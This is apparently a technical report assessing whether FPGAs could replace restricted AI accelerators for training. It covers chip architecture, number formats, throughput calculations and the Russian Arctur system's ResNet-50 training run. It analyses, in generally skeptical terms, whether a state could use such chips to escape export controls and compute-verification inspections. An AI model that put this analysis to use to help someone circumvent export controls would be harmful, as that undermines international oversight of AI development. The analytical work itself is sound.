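# FPGAs and other reconfigurable chips as substitute hardware for AI training

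## What an FPGA is and what AI training asks of a chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. An ordinary processor can run different software, but its adders, multipliers and wires are fixed. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of small logic blocks, which the owner configures to form a circuit. The same chip can filter a radar signal one month and route network packets the next. Xilinx, now part of AMD, produced the first commercially viable FPGA in 1985, with 64 logic blocks. Its longtime rival is Altera, whose chips were sold under the Intel name for years.

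FPGAs attract interest as hardware for training AI models because of the rules on other chips. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of cutting-edge AI chips to China. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists graphics processing units (GPUs), tensor processing units and application-specific integrated circuits among the types the rules target. The US export-control agency, BIS, went further in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), warning that access to advanced chips for AI training could serve military-intelligence and weapons uses in countries including China. Proposals for international agreements also focus on AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have a supervisory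 body verify that nobody uses AI chips for large-scale training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification methods, covers only AI accelerators and leaves consumer GPUs and ordinary processors to further research. FPGAs already sell widely for civilian and military uses. DigiKey, an electronics distributor, markets AMD's biggest models for networking, machine learning, radar and early-warning systems. A state short of accelerators might therefore try to buy FPGAs and train on those.

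### Inside the chip

The basic logic element of an FPGA is the lookup table, a small memory that stores the output for every possible input. A table with six inputs has 2⁶ = 64 one-bit entries. It can implement any logical function of six inputs because, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains, the entries store the function's truth table. Each table is paired with a flip-flop, a one-bit store that holds the result until the next clock tick and so keeps long chains of tables synchronized. In most commercial chips, eight to ten of these pairs make up a logic block, according to Boutros, Arora and Betz (2024) in *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture for Deep Learning*.

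Wires run between the blocks, and programmable switches at the junctions determine which wires connect. Stored bits control each switch. According to Boutros and colleagues, the routing switches that provide this flexibility take up more than half the area of a logic block and its surrounding wiring.

Neural networks rely mainly on multiplication, which lookup tables do inefficiently. To multiply two four-bit numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other and then adds the partial results. Many of the tables only pass a bit to an adder, and the logic required grows with the square of the number of bits. Manufacturers therefore build fixed multiply-and-add circuits into the chip. These are called DSP blocks because they were first used for digital signal processing in radio equipment. A DSP block in Intel's Stratix 10 performs one 27-bit or two 18-bit integer multiplications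 at a time. Some newer devices have circuits designed for AI. Intel's Stratix 10 NX replaces the DSP blocks with "tensor blocks" for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and many of AMD's Versal chips have AI engines, which are fixed vector processors beside the programmable logic.

Memory on an FPGA comes in two main forms. Thousands of small blocks, typically of 20 or 36 kilobits, are spread across the chip next to the logic. A circuit can read all of them at once with a delay of one or two clock cycles, which gives very high bandwidth but little capacity. Some models add high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package. Transceivers, which are high-speed serial ports at the edge of the device, carry data to and from other chips.

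The VU37P, a large FPGA listed in AMD's *UltraScale+ FPGAs Product Selection Guide*, has 1.3 million lookup tables, 9,024 DSP blocks, 96 transceivers that each run at up to 32.75 gigabits per second, and 8 gigabytes of HBM. Its on-chip memory blocks hold about 43 megabytes in total. HBM is far from standard on FPGAs. Only one of the nine series in AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) offers it, and that series has no AI engines.

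A file called the bitstream turns this grid into a working circuit. It holds the contents of every lookup table, the setting of every switch and the mode of every DSP and memory block. Engineers usually start from a register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies which values move where on each clock tick. The manufacturer's software translates this description into lookup tables and fixed blocks, assigns each a place on the chip and routes the wires between them. This takes hours for a neural-network design, but loading the finished bitstream takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

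### What reconfigurability costs

A GPU is less flexible than an FPGA but more flexible than a single-purpose chip. It has thousands of arithmetic units with fixed wiring and number formats, controlled by a stream of instructions, so a new neural network needs only a new program. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), such as Google's tensor processing unit, gives up more flexibility for speed and efficiency, and nobody can change its circuits after fabrication. An FPGA needs no instruction stream because data can flow directly from one arithmetic unit to the next along a path laid out for that calculation. *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists lower peak performance than GPUs or ASICs, limited on-chip memory, long compilation and the need for hardware expertise as drawbacks of FPGAs.

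*Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) gives the classic measurement of the penalty. Kuon and Rose built the same benchmark circuits on an Altera FPGA and as conventional fixed chips, both in 90-nanometre technology. Circuits made only of lookup tables and flip-flops took on average 35 times as much silicon on the FPGA. Using hard multipliers and memories reduced the ratio to as little as 18, and Kuon and Rose estimated that heavy use of them could bring it below five. The FPGA versions were also three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much dynamic power (the power used in switching).

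Those ratios are nearly twenty years old and leave out input and output circuits, so they don't show the exact gap today. The area penalty for matrix multiplication, which relies heavily on hard blocks, should be much less than 35-fold. The speed penalty is harder to reduce, since hard blocks helped less with speed than with area in the original measurements. Signals still have to cross the programmable wiring, and the longest path between two blocks limits the clock speed of the whole design. *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025) reports that the wiring delay is often two to five times the logic delay. In practice FPGA designs often run at 100 to 500 megahertz, against 3 to 4 gigahertz for ordinary processors, according to *A High-Fidelity Flow Solver for Unstructured Meshes on Field-Programmable Gate Arrays* (2021), so an FPGA can make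 up for its slower clock only by doing more work in each cycle.

### What training does that inference does not

A neural network is mostly a sequence of matrix multiplications with simpler functions between them. The entries of its matrices are its parameters, or weights. According to Taka (2026), in *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning*, matrix multiplication takes up to 90% of execution time. Inference means running a trained network, which passes an input through its layers once to produce an answer and leaves the weights unchanged.

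Training starts with the same forward pass, on a batch of examples whose right answers are known. The difference between the network's output and the right answers yields a single number, the loss. Then comes the backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers and computes the gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Finally the optimiser, the rule for changing the weights, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

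w ← w − η × g

where w is the parameter, g its gradient and η a small step size. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every parameter. The cycle then repeats with another batch, commonly many thousands of times. The text that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its language model of 2020, came to more than 570 gigabytes.

Training places demands on hardware that inference does not. The chip or nearby fast memory must hold the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, as well as the weights, gradients and optimiser data. If many chips each process part of a batch, they must combine their gradients before updating the weights, so the links between them carry heavy traffic on every step.

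FPGAs have done well in inference partly because inference can avoid all this. Boutros and colleagues give the example of HPIPE, a tool that builds a custom circuit for a particular image-recognition network and keeps all the weights on the chip. On an Intel Stratix 10, it processed single images at four times the rate of an Nvidia V100 GPU. When the GPU processed eight images at a time, the FPGA's rate was only 1.4 times as high, because larger batches keep a GPU's arithmetic units busier. Training can use large batches because nobody is waiting for an individual answer, so this advantage of the FPGA largely disappears. Boutros and colleagues judge inference the better match for FPGAs and devote most of their survey to it.

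### Number formats and the cost of a training run

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent sets the range of sizes a number format can represent, and the fraction sets the format's precision.

| Format | Bits | Exponent and fraction bits | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 and 23 | Running sums and the reference copy of the weights |
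| BF16 | 16 | 8 and 7 | Most matrix multiplication in training |
| FP8 | 8 | 4 and 3, or 5 and 2 | Inference, and part of the work in some training runs |
| INT8 | 8 | None: whole numbers from −128 to 127 | Mainly inference |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 at half the size, which suits training because gradients can be extremely small. INT8 has no exponent, so values of very different sizes need separate scaling. A high INT8 figure on an FPGA data sheet is therefore a poor guide to how fast the chip could train. One advantage of FPGAs, which Taka stresses, is that they can adopt a new format by changing their circuit, while a GPU's formats are fixed at design time. For example, Microsoft's FPGA system for inference, Brainwave, used an 8-bit floating-point format that fitted 2.9 times as many multiply-and-add units into a given area as INT8.

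Peak throughput is the most arithmetic a chip could do per second:

peak = 2 × multiply-and-add units × clock frequency

The factor of two arises because a multiplication and an addition count as separate operations. TFLOPS stands for trillions of floating-point operations per second, and TOPS is the usual unit for integer work. Sustained throughput is what the chip achieves in a real run, and utilisation is sustained throughput divided by peak. Sustained throughput falls below peak because arithmetic units sit idle while data arrive from memory, or because the work does not fit the hardware. For example, a unit that can multiply eight pairs of numbers at once wastes a quarter of its capacity when it has only six pairs to multiply.

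The total work of a training run follows a simple rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule applies to dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token (a word or fragment of a word). On the forward pass, each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications of the same size for each layer, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer. These add 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. The optimiser's update adds a negligible amount because it happens only once per batch. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens that language models make, which require more computation as the text gets longer. Recomputing intermediate results to save memory adds up to one more forward pass, which raises the factor from 6 towards 8.

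A training run that is small by current standards, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens of text, needs about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak BF16 speed as 1,979 TFLOPS, which assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Without that assumption the peak is about 989 TFLOPS, and a single H100 running at that speed would need about 490 days. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, it would need nearly three and a half years, and a thousand H100s would need a little over a day if the links between them were fast enough.

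### The claim in six premises

The proposition that a state could train useful AI models on FPGAs in place of accelerators rests on six premises:

1. A single FPGA can do enough arithmetic per second, in number formats that training can use.
2. It can sustain a reasonable share of that speed through complete training steps, backward pass included.
3. Its memory has room for weights, gradients and intermediate results, and its memory and links move data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.
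4. Engineers can program the chips for training within a useful time, and can adapt the design when the model changes.
5. The state can obtain enough chips, and enough electricity to run them.
6. The chips escape export controls and the inspections of any compute agreement.

Buying more chips can make up for some of an FPGA's weaknesses. If an FPGA sustains a tenth of an accelerator's speed, ten times as many might do the same work, so a shortfall under the first two premises raises the cost under the fifth. The larger order also makes the sixth premise harder to satisfy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would exempt hardware from monitoring based on the type and number of chips in a data centre, and a very large FPGA cluster could fail to qualify because of its chip count alone. The sixth premise doesn't hold by default either. The Insider reports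 that FPGAs above a fairly low performance threshold already counted as dual-use goods, although FPGAs for military technology still reach Russia.

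## Peak low-precision arithmetic on one chip

The first premise is that a single FPGA can do enough arithmetic per second in number formats that training can use. Published peaks range from about 6 trillion operations per second for one large FPGA to just over 400 trillion for another. Much of this variation comes from differences in number format and type of multiplier circuit, and the highest figures are often for formats of little use in training.

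### The peak of an ordinary FPGA

The VU37P (full name XCVU37P) is a useful starting point because it has no circuits designed for AI. Levin, Sorokin and Kovalenko (2026), in *Rapid Training of Neural Networks Using the Arctur Reconfigurable Computer System*, describe a Russian computer that uses these chips in boards of six. Each board has a peak of 38.16 TFLOPS in an 18-bit floating-point format, or 6.36 TFLOPS per chip, at a clock frequency of 500 megahertz. Since peak throughput is twice the number of multiply-add units times the clock frequency, the number of units follows:

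6.36 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 500 × 10⁶) = 6,360 multiply-add units

The chip has 9,024 DSP blocks, so there are about seven floating-point units for every ten blocks. Besides multiplying, a floating-point unit must add the exponents of the two numbers and line up their fractions before summing, and lookup tables usually do part of that work. The number of DSP blocks alone therefore doesn't determine how many floating-point units will fit.

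For the same chip, AMD lists an INT8 peak of 28.1 TOPS from the DSP blocks. That figure matches a calculation in which every block completes an average of 1.75 multiply-adds per clock tick and the clock runs at about 890 megahertz:

2 × 9,024 × 1.75 × 890 × 10⁶ ≈ 28.1 × 10¹²

At Arctur's 500 megahertz, the same blocks would peak at 15.8 TOPS. Complete designs rarely run as fast as a DSP block can on its own, so a data-sheet peak for an FPGA is more optimistic than one for a GPU, whose clock the manufacturer sets.

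### Packing several multiplications into one block

A DSP block on the VU37P multiplies a 27-bit number by an 18-bit number. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers leaves most of that circuit idle, so engineers place two small numbers side by side in the wide input. A decimal example shows how this works. To multiply both 3 and 5 by 7, one can write 3,005 × 7 = 21,035 and read off the two answers, 21 and 35. In binary the same step is

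(2ᴸ × a₁ + a₀) × b = 2ᴸ × (a₁ × b) + (a₀ × b)

where L is the number of bits by which a₁ is shifted. If L is large enough, the two products don't overlap. They must share the multiplier b, which suits matrix multiplication because each input value meets many different weights.

Xilinx (2016) promoted this method for INT8 inference. *Arithmetic Packing on Wide Integer Datapaths in DSP Primitives* (Bornträger, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts its average at 1.75 multiply-adds per block per clock cycle, and later researchers reached two. With 4-bit numbers, engineers can pack two values into each input and get four products at once. Four products instead of 1.75 should make INT4 about 2.3 times as fast as INT8, but Xilinx (2020) reported a gain of up to 77% on real hardware, also for inference.

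When numbers are packed, a negative number in one lane disturbs the lane to its left, and running sums can spill over in the same way. Designers have usually corrected for this with extra lookup tables, but Bornträger and colleagues moved part of the correction into an adder that already exists inside the DSP block. On a small image-recognition network, their designs used 21% fewer lookup tables and processed 36% more frames per second for each DSP block than the standard version of AMD's tool. The newer DSP blocks in AMD's Versal chips can do three 8-bit multiplications without packing, so packing helps there only with very narrow numbers.

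All of these gains apply to integers. In ordinary floating point, each product has its own exponent, and the circuit has to align the products before it can add them. Packing can still speed up the multiplication of the fractions, but not the alignment.

### Multipliers made of lookup tables

Lookup tables can also form multipliers, and on some chips they have a higher peak throughput than the DSP blocks. AMD Xilinx's *Versal ACAP AI Core Series Product Selection Guide* (2022) gives separate peaks for parts of the VC1902, a Versal chip with about 900,000 lookup tables. The programmable logic reaches 29 TOPS in INT8 and 112 TOPS in INT4, while the DSP blocks reach 13.6 TOPS in INT8. The nearly fourfold rise from INT8 to INT4 is consistent with the logic needed for a multiplier growing with the square of the number of bits.

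These figures are upper limits, because a real design also needs lookup tables for control, moving data and adding up results, and cannot use them all for multipliers. Even the DSP figure depends on the assumed clock frequency. AMD's 13.6 TOPS implies about 1.15 gigahertz, while Taka gives only 7 TOPS for the same blocks at 600 megahertz. An FPGA's peak therefore depends on the number format, the clock frequency and how the chip is divided between multipliers and everything else.

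### Two ways to add fixed AI circuits

Manufacturers recognise that programmable logic and ordinary DSP blocks are poorly suited to large neural networks. AMD's *AI Inference with Versal AI Core Series* states that bit-level wiring and fine-grained programmability add overhead that limits how far DSP blocks can scale. Manufacturers have responded by adding more fixed arithmetic circuits to the chip, either within the programmable logic or beside it.

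Intel chose to put it within the logic. Its Stratix 10 NX has 3,960 tensor blocks in place of DSP blocks. Each tensor block contains three small engines, and each engine multiplies ten pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products on every tick. That makes 30 multiply-adds per block. At 600 megahertz, the peak is

2 × 3,960 × 30 × 600 × 10⁶ ≈ 143 × 10¹²

or 143 TOPS. To make room, Intel removed many of the high-precision modes of the old DSP block.

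The tensor blocks still depend on the programmable wiring around them, which limits the clock speed. Taka tried 100 designs for multiplying INT8 matrices on this chip, and the fastest reached 68 TOPS, less than half the official peak. It used 87% of the tensor blocks, and one in every 18 of those only loaded data. The larger loss came from the clock, which ran at 349 megahertz. The official peak assumes that every block is busy at 600 megahertz, which Taka considers infeasible in practice.

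The DSP blocks in Altera's more recent Agilex 5 family can add up several products at once, as a tensor block does, but they keep various features of the older blocks. For a larger Agilex chip, the AGF027, Altera's rival AMD gives a peak of 61 INT8 TOPS in a sales document, so the figure deserves some caution. Achronix, a smaller FPGA maker, builds "machine learning processor" blocks into its Speedster7t chips, with arrays of multipliers, adders and memory close together.

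AMD put its own fixed arithmetic beside the programmable logic. The VC1902 has 400 AI engines, laid out in a grid of 8 rows and 50 columns. Each is a small vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at the same time, and can do 128 INT8 multiply-adds per tick. According to AMD's *AI Engine* page, the engines run at up to 1.3 gigahertz. They can do so because their internal wiring is permanent. The peak is

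2 × 400 × 128 × 1.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 133 × 10¹²

or 133 TOPS, before counting the DSP blocks and lookup tables.

The VC1902's headline INT8 figure is a poor guide to its training speed, however, because most training uses BF16. Each engine has no dedicated BF16 circuits and must run BF16 on its much slower FP32 units, at 16 operations per tick. The chip's BF16 peak is therefore about 8.3 TFLOPS, a sixteenth of the INT8 figure.

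AMD's next design, AIE-ML, largely fixed this problem. Each engine performs 512 INT8 or 256 BF16 operations per clock cycle, counting multiplications and additions separately. The VC2802 has 304 of these engines, giving it peaks of 202 TOPS in INT8 and about 101 TFLOPS in BF16. AMD also lists a peak of 405 TOPS for multiplying 8-bit numbers by 4-bit ones. A later version of the design doubles the rate per engine and adds FP8. *AMD Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 for Vision and Automotive* (Knopp, Chu and Ahmad, 2024) estimates 184 TFLOPS in FP8 and 92 TFLOPS in BF16 for the 2VE3858, the largest chip in that generation's AI Edge series. These estimates were made before the chip was manufactured, but AMD's product page still lists the matching INT8 figure of 184 TOPS.

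### FPGAs beside Nvidia's accelerators

The table below gives peaks without any credit for skipping zeros. For the Versal chips it counts only the AI engines.

| Chip | Format | Peak, trillions of operations per second | Year of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VU37P | 18-bit float | 6.36 | 2026 | Levin and colleagues |
| AMD VU37P, DSP blocks | INT8 | 28.1 | 2026 | AMD |
| Altera Agilex AGF027 | INT8 | 61 | 2023 | AMD, a competitor |
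| Intel Stratix 10 NX 2100 | INT8 | 143 | 2026 | Taka |
| AMD VC1902 | INT8 | 133 | 2022 | AMD Xilinx |
| AMD VC1902 | BF16 | 8.3 | Undated | Calculated from AMD |
| AMD VC2802 | INT8 | 202 | 2022 | AMD Xilinx |
| AMD VC2802 | BF16 | 101 | Undated | Calculated from AMD |
| AMD 2VE3858 | FP8 | 184 | 2024 | Knopp and colleagues |
| AMD 2VE3858 | BF16 | 92 | 2024 | Knopp and colleagues |
| Nvidia A100 | TF32 (19-bit float) | 156 | 2026 | Levin and colleagues |
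| Nvidia H100 | BF16 | 989 | Undated | NVIDIA |

In BF16, the best Versal chip in the table has about a tenth of the H100's peak. The VU37P's 18-bit peak is about 1/25 of the A100's peak in TF32, a format of nearly the same width, and less than 1/150 of the H100's BF16 peak. Nvidia has released faster accelerators since the H100, so the gap with its current products is wider.

AMD's newer engines have not narrowed the gap. Each engine in the 2VE3858 does twice as much BF16 work per clock cycle as one in the VC2802, but AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 Product Selection Guide* (2025) lists only 144 engines, less than half as many as the VC2802 has, so the newer chip's BF16 peak is slightly lower. AMD designed it for cars, robots and cameras, where power use and cost matter more than throughput. The engine design would allow a larger array, but a state that relies on imports can only buy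 the chips that manufacturers make.

### Which formats training tolerates

How much of this arithmetic is useful depends on how few bits training needs. BF16 is the safe choice. FP8 has also worked at large scale. In 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used it for most of the matrix multiplication in training its V3 language model. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of the matrix multiplication in a 4-bit floating-point format, and its accuracy stayed close to that of a version trained in FP8. Both teams kept the more sensitive calculations in wider formats, so a chip for this kind of training also needs good BF16 and FP32 arithmetic.

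These results are of limited help to FPGAs. Among the Versal chips in the table, only the 2VE3858 has FP8 circuits. Its FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, but the H100 also doubles its speed in FP8, so the H100's peak is still about eleven times as high.

Training with integers alone would let an FPGA use its high INT8 throughput, and researchers have tried this on small networks. Venkataramanaiah, Ma and colleagues (2019) built an FPGA system that handled every stage of training for image-recognition networks in 16-bit fixed point, which stores numbers as integers with a set position for the binary point. *LocalTrain* (2026) describes integer-only training on the KV260, a small AMD board. The trained networks correctly classified 76.6% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 91.8% from SVHN, a set of house-number images.

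The layers in *LocalTrain* learn from local classifiers, so no error signal has to travel back through the whole network. This avoids one of the hardest parts of integer training, because an integer format can round that signal to zero unless something rescales it. Networks with four convolutional layers are also much smaller than a language model with billions of parameters. The evidence doesn't justify treating the VC1902's 133 INT8 TOPS as training throughput for large models.

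### Does freedom of format gain anything?

An FPGA's owner can choose its number formats. Arctur's 18-bit format, for example, has a sign bit, an 8-bit exponent and a 9-bit fraction, which is one bit shorter than TF32's. Levin and colleagues found that the shorter fraction introduces an error of about 0.07%, which training can easily tolerate.

The 18-bit format's gain in speed is less clear. Floating-point formats don't store the leading 1 of the fraction, so the circuit multiplies 10-bit numbers. Placing two of these in one input, far enough apart to keep their 20-bit products separate, takes 30 bits, but the DSP block's wider input has only 27. BF16 multiplies 8-bit numbers, and two of them need only 24 bits, so a designer could in principle fit two BF16 multiplications into a block that has room for only one in the 18-bit format. The 18-bit format takes less logic than FP32 and is more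 precise than BF16, but it doesn't make better use of the DSP blocks.

Formats with shared exponents are more promising. A group of values, such as eight or sixteen, shares one exponent, and each value keeps only its sign and a short fraction. The chip can multiply and add the fractions within a group as integers and handle the exponent once at the end. This suits DSP blocks because the packing methods for INT8 and INT4 apply directly. On a VU37P at 500 megahertz, an 8-bit version could approach the INT8 peak of 15.8 TOPS, about two and a half times the peak in Arctur's 18-bit format. Some of that gain would be lost to the logic that finds the largest exponent in each group and shifts the other values to match.

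Fixed hardware now uses the same idea. The 2VE3858 supports two shared-exponent formats, MX9 and MX6, which use about nine and six bits per value. MX9 runs at the same speed as FP8, and MX6 runs twice as fast, at 369 TFLOPS. In AMD's internal tests, MX9 counted as a drop-in replacement for FP32 in 35 of 44 AI models, and MX6 in 25. The tests appear to cover finished models, so they are weak evidence about training. Nvidia's 4-bit training format also gives small groups of values a common scale factor. Once a new format proves useful, chip designers can build it into fixed circuits that run far faster than an FPGA. An FPGA has an advantage only with formats that those designers have not yet adopted, and such a format would have to use many times fewer resources per operation than BF16 to make up for the FPGA's lower peak.

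Lookup tables have the best chance of competing with dedicated arithmetic units when the numbers are very narrow. In INT4, the VC1902's lookup tables have a peak of 112 TOPS, not far below the 133 TOPS that its AI engines reach when one of the two numbers being multiplied has 4 bits. Lookup tables would become more competitive if training moved to formats of two or three bits. But 112 TOPS is only about a ninth of what an H100 offers in BF16, a format that is much easier to train in, and it assumes that the lookup tables are all used for arithmetic.

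### Is a Versal chip still an FPGA?

One might object that the Versal figures have little to do with FPGAs, since most of the arithmetic takes place in fixed processors. AMD's own breakdown supports this view:

| INT8 peak, TOPS | VC1902 | VC2802 |
|---|---|---|
| AI engines | 133 | 202 |
| DSP blocks | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Programmable logic | 29 | 17 |
| Share from AI engines | 76% | 89% |

Between the two chips, AMD increased the engines' peak by half and cut the amount of programmable logic. Programmers write code for the engines in C or C++, as they would for other processors, and cannot change the number formats. AMD's Ryzen AI processors for PCs contain neural processing units that descend from this design and have the same kind of vector processor, but no FPGA logic around it. The second generation of these units has a peak of 50 TOPS.

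In Taka's design for the VC1902, the programmable logic stores the matrices, cuts them into pieces of the right size and adds up the partial results from the engines. The design reached 77 TOPS in INT8, about 60% of the engines' peak at the 1.25 gigahertz that Taka used, and needed only about a tenth of the lookup tables. When Taka lowered the logic's clock from 290 to 250 megahertz, throughput fell by less than 1.5%. The logic began to limit the engines only below 250 megahertz, with a loss of about 16% at 200 megahertz.

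The objection is right about peak arithmetic. A Versal chip with AI engines is a small AI accelerator that shares its package with an FPGA. It can still support the first premise, because a state that needs computing power can use it whichever part of the chip provides it. The distinction matters more for regulation, because a VC2802 scores higher than a VU37P under rules based on total processing performance (TPP). The Stratix 10 NX falls in between, because its multipliers are fixed but the programmable wiring still sets their speed. For a buyer who can get only conventional FPGAs, without either kind of AI circuit, the starting point is the VU37P's 6.36 TFLOPS.

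## Sustained speed in real training

A peak of 6.36 TFLOPS is useful to a state only if the chip's multipliers stay busy through complete training steps, including the backward pass. The second premise concerns utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chip sustains during training. The best evidence comes from Arctur, the Russian computer built from VU37P chips. Levin and colleagues measured 72.6% utilisation when it trained a standard image-recognition network, against about 15% for an Nvidia A100. Even so, the 12 FPGAs in the test were slower than a single A100 running in a faster number format.

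### The Arctur training run

An Arctur block is a rack-mounted unit about 13 centimetres high. It holds 96 VU37P FPGAs, six on each of 16 boards, immersed in a cooling liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. Its peak speed is 610 TFLOPS in the 18-bit format. Levin, Sorokin and Kovalenko work at the company in Taganrog that developed the format, and they present the system as a foundation for domestic supercomputers, although AMD designs the FPGAs.

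The test network was ResNet-50 (version 1.5), which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has about 25 million parameters. Engineers have used it as a benchmark for years, so published training speeds exist for many machines. Levin and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 224 × 224 pixel images in batches of 256. Their design ran on 12 FPGAs across two boards at 500 megahertz and processed 2,200 images per second. Designs of this kind take about three months to produce.

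Their figures imply 25.2 billion operations per image for the forward and backward passes together. The sustained speed is therefore

2,200 × 25.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 55.4 × 10¹² operations per second

or 55.4 TFLOPS. The two boards have a combined peak of 76.3 TFLOPS, which gives the utilisation of 72.6%. Each FPGA sustained 4.62 TFLOPS.

The utilisation makes the FPGAs look somewhat better than it should, because Arctur's peak is based on a clock speed of only 500 megahertz. AMD's own peak for the DSP blocks is based on about 890 megahertz, which would put the same run's utilisation at about 41%.

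### How the pipeline keeps the multipliers busy

A GPU normally works through a network one layer at a time, writing each layer's results to memory before starting the next. Its arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data or for other units to finish. Levin and colleagues use the term "dataflow discontinuity" for a point where data stops flowing because a later step needs a result that an earlier step has not finished computing.

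Arctur's design lays out the whole network as one physical pipeline across the 12 chips, with a separate circuit for each layer. An image passes through it as follows:

1. The pixels stream into the first layer's circuit. Results flow straight on to the second layer's circuit, and a copy goes into HBM for the backward pass.
2. The stream continues through 51 circuits for convolution and pooling, then through one that assigns the image to a category. A further circuit compares the answer with the correct label and computes the error.
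3. The error travels back through a second chain of circuits, which use the stored copies to compute gradients.
4. Each circuit in this chain adds up the gradients for its own weights over all 256 images in the batch.
5. When the batch is complete, update circuits overwrite the weights, and the next batch enters the pipeline.

Many images are in the pipeline at once, each at a different stage, so most of the circuits are busy at any moment. The slowest circuit holds up all the others, so designers balance the layers by giving each one multipliers in proportion to its work.

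Batch normalisation interrupts the flow. This step rescales a layer's outputs so that they have a standard average and spread, which keeps training stable. The circuit can't know the average until the last value has arrived, and until then the next circuit has nothing to do. In the simple model that Levin and colleagues use, the processing time doubles:

T = 2 × N × t

where N is the number of sets of data and t is the time needed to read one. Yan, Koch and Sinnen (2024), in *A survey on FPGA-based accelerator for ML models*, also list batch normalisation as a possible bottleneck, since its statistics cover a whole batch and are hard to compute in parallel on an FPGA.

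The remedy is to replace the exact calculation with an approximation that requires no waiting. Arctur stores a mean and a variance for each layer and updates them after each batch, so it apparently normalises new images with statistics from earlier batches. This keeps the data moving but departs from the usual training procedure, and the network might learn less well. Levin and colleagues do not report the trained network's accuracy. *LocalTrain* uses a related shortcut, taking the scale for converting results to 8 bits from earlier batches. In a software test, this changed accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points compared with using the current batch.

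The weight update causes another interruption. The chip can't finish updating the weights until it has the gradients from the whole batch, and the next batch needs the new weights. If writing the weights takes as long as processing the data, the total time doubles here too. Arctur divides the memory into p separate pages and writes to all of them at once, which reduces the time to

T = N × (time for data + time for weights ÷ p)

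With 16 pages, for example, an update that would have doubled the processing time adds only about 6%.

### The A100 in mixed precision

Levin and colleagues compared Arctur with one A100, using Nvidia's figure of 938 images per second in TF32. That rate corresponds to 23.6 TFLOPS, or about 15% of the A100's TF32 peak, so they conclude that Arctur's utilisation is almost 4.8 times as high. They chose TF32 because its 19 bits are close to Arctur's 18.

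The A100 trains much faster in mixed precision, which uses the 16-bit format FP16 for most of the multiplication and FP32 for more sensitive steps. NVIDIA reported 2,470 images per second in this mode for the same GPU and network. Mixed precision does not appear to reduce accuracy, since the network reached 77.12% with it and 76.95% in TF32 after 90 passes through the training data. FP16 has a ten-bit fraction, one bit longer than that of Arctur's format, but its shorter exponent gives it a much narrower range.

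The table uses the same count of 25.2 billion operations per image for every machine. The A100's peak in FP16 is 312 TFLOPS.

| Hardware | Format | Images per second | Sustained TFLOPS | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 VU37Ps | 18-bit float | 2,200 | 55.4 | 72.6% |
| 1 A100 | TF32 | 938 | 23.6 | 15.1% |
| 1 A100 | Mixed precision | 2,470 | 62.2 | 19.9% |
| 96 VU37Ps (full block) | 18-bit float | 17,600 | 443.5 | 72.7% |
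| 8 A100s | TF32 | 7,248 | 182.6 | 14.6% |
| 8 A100s | Mixed precision | 16,621 | 418.8 | 16.8% |

In mixed precision, Arctur's advantage in utilisation falls from 4.8 times to 3.6 times. One A100 does the work of about 13.5 VU37Ps, because its FP16 peak is 49 times that of a VU37P in the 18-bit format and the FPGA's better utilisation makes up only a small part of the difference. In another benchmark with different software, NVIDIA recorded 2,711 images per second, which would take almost 15 VU37Ps to match.

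A full Arctur block is therefore roughly as fast as one DGX A100, Nvidia's server with eight A100s. Nvidia reports 17,400 images per second for a version of this server with less memory, within about 1% of the figure for 96 FPGAs. The A100 came out in 2020, and Nvidia has since released several faster generations.

### What Levin and colleagues measured and what they projected

Levin and colleagues describe experiments on 12 FPGAs. They write as if the full block of 96 chips had also reached 17,600 images per second, but they give no details of such a run, and the figure appears to have been calculated, since it is exactly eight times 2,200. That speed is plausible within one block, but extending the design takes extra work. Either eight copies of the pipeline would have to combine their gradients after every batch, or a single larger pipeline would have to split each layer among more chips.

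The energy comparison uses similar estimates. Levin and colleagues report that the block consumes about 11 kilowatts, based on their experimental data. For the DGX A100, they estimate 4.9 kilowatts from Nvidia's figures for a smaller machine with four GPUs. This gives Arctur 40.3 billion operations per joule and the DGX 37.3 billion, an 8% advantage for Arctur.

That advantage disappears in mixed precision. At 4.9 kilowatts, eight A100s would train on about 3.4 images per joule, compared with 1.6 for the Arctur block. The A100s might use more power in this mode, but even at the DGX A100's listed 6.5 kilowatts, they would train on about 2.6 images per joule.

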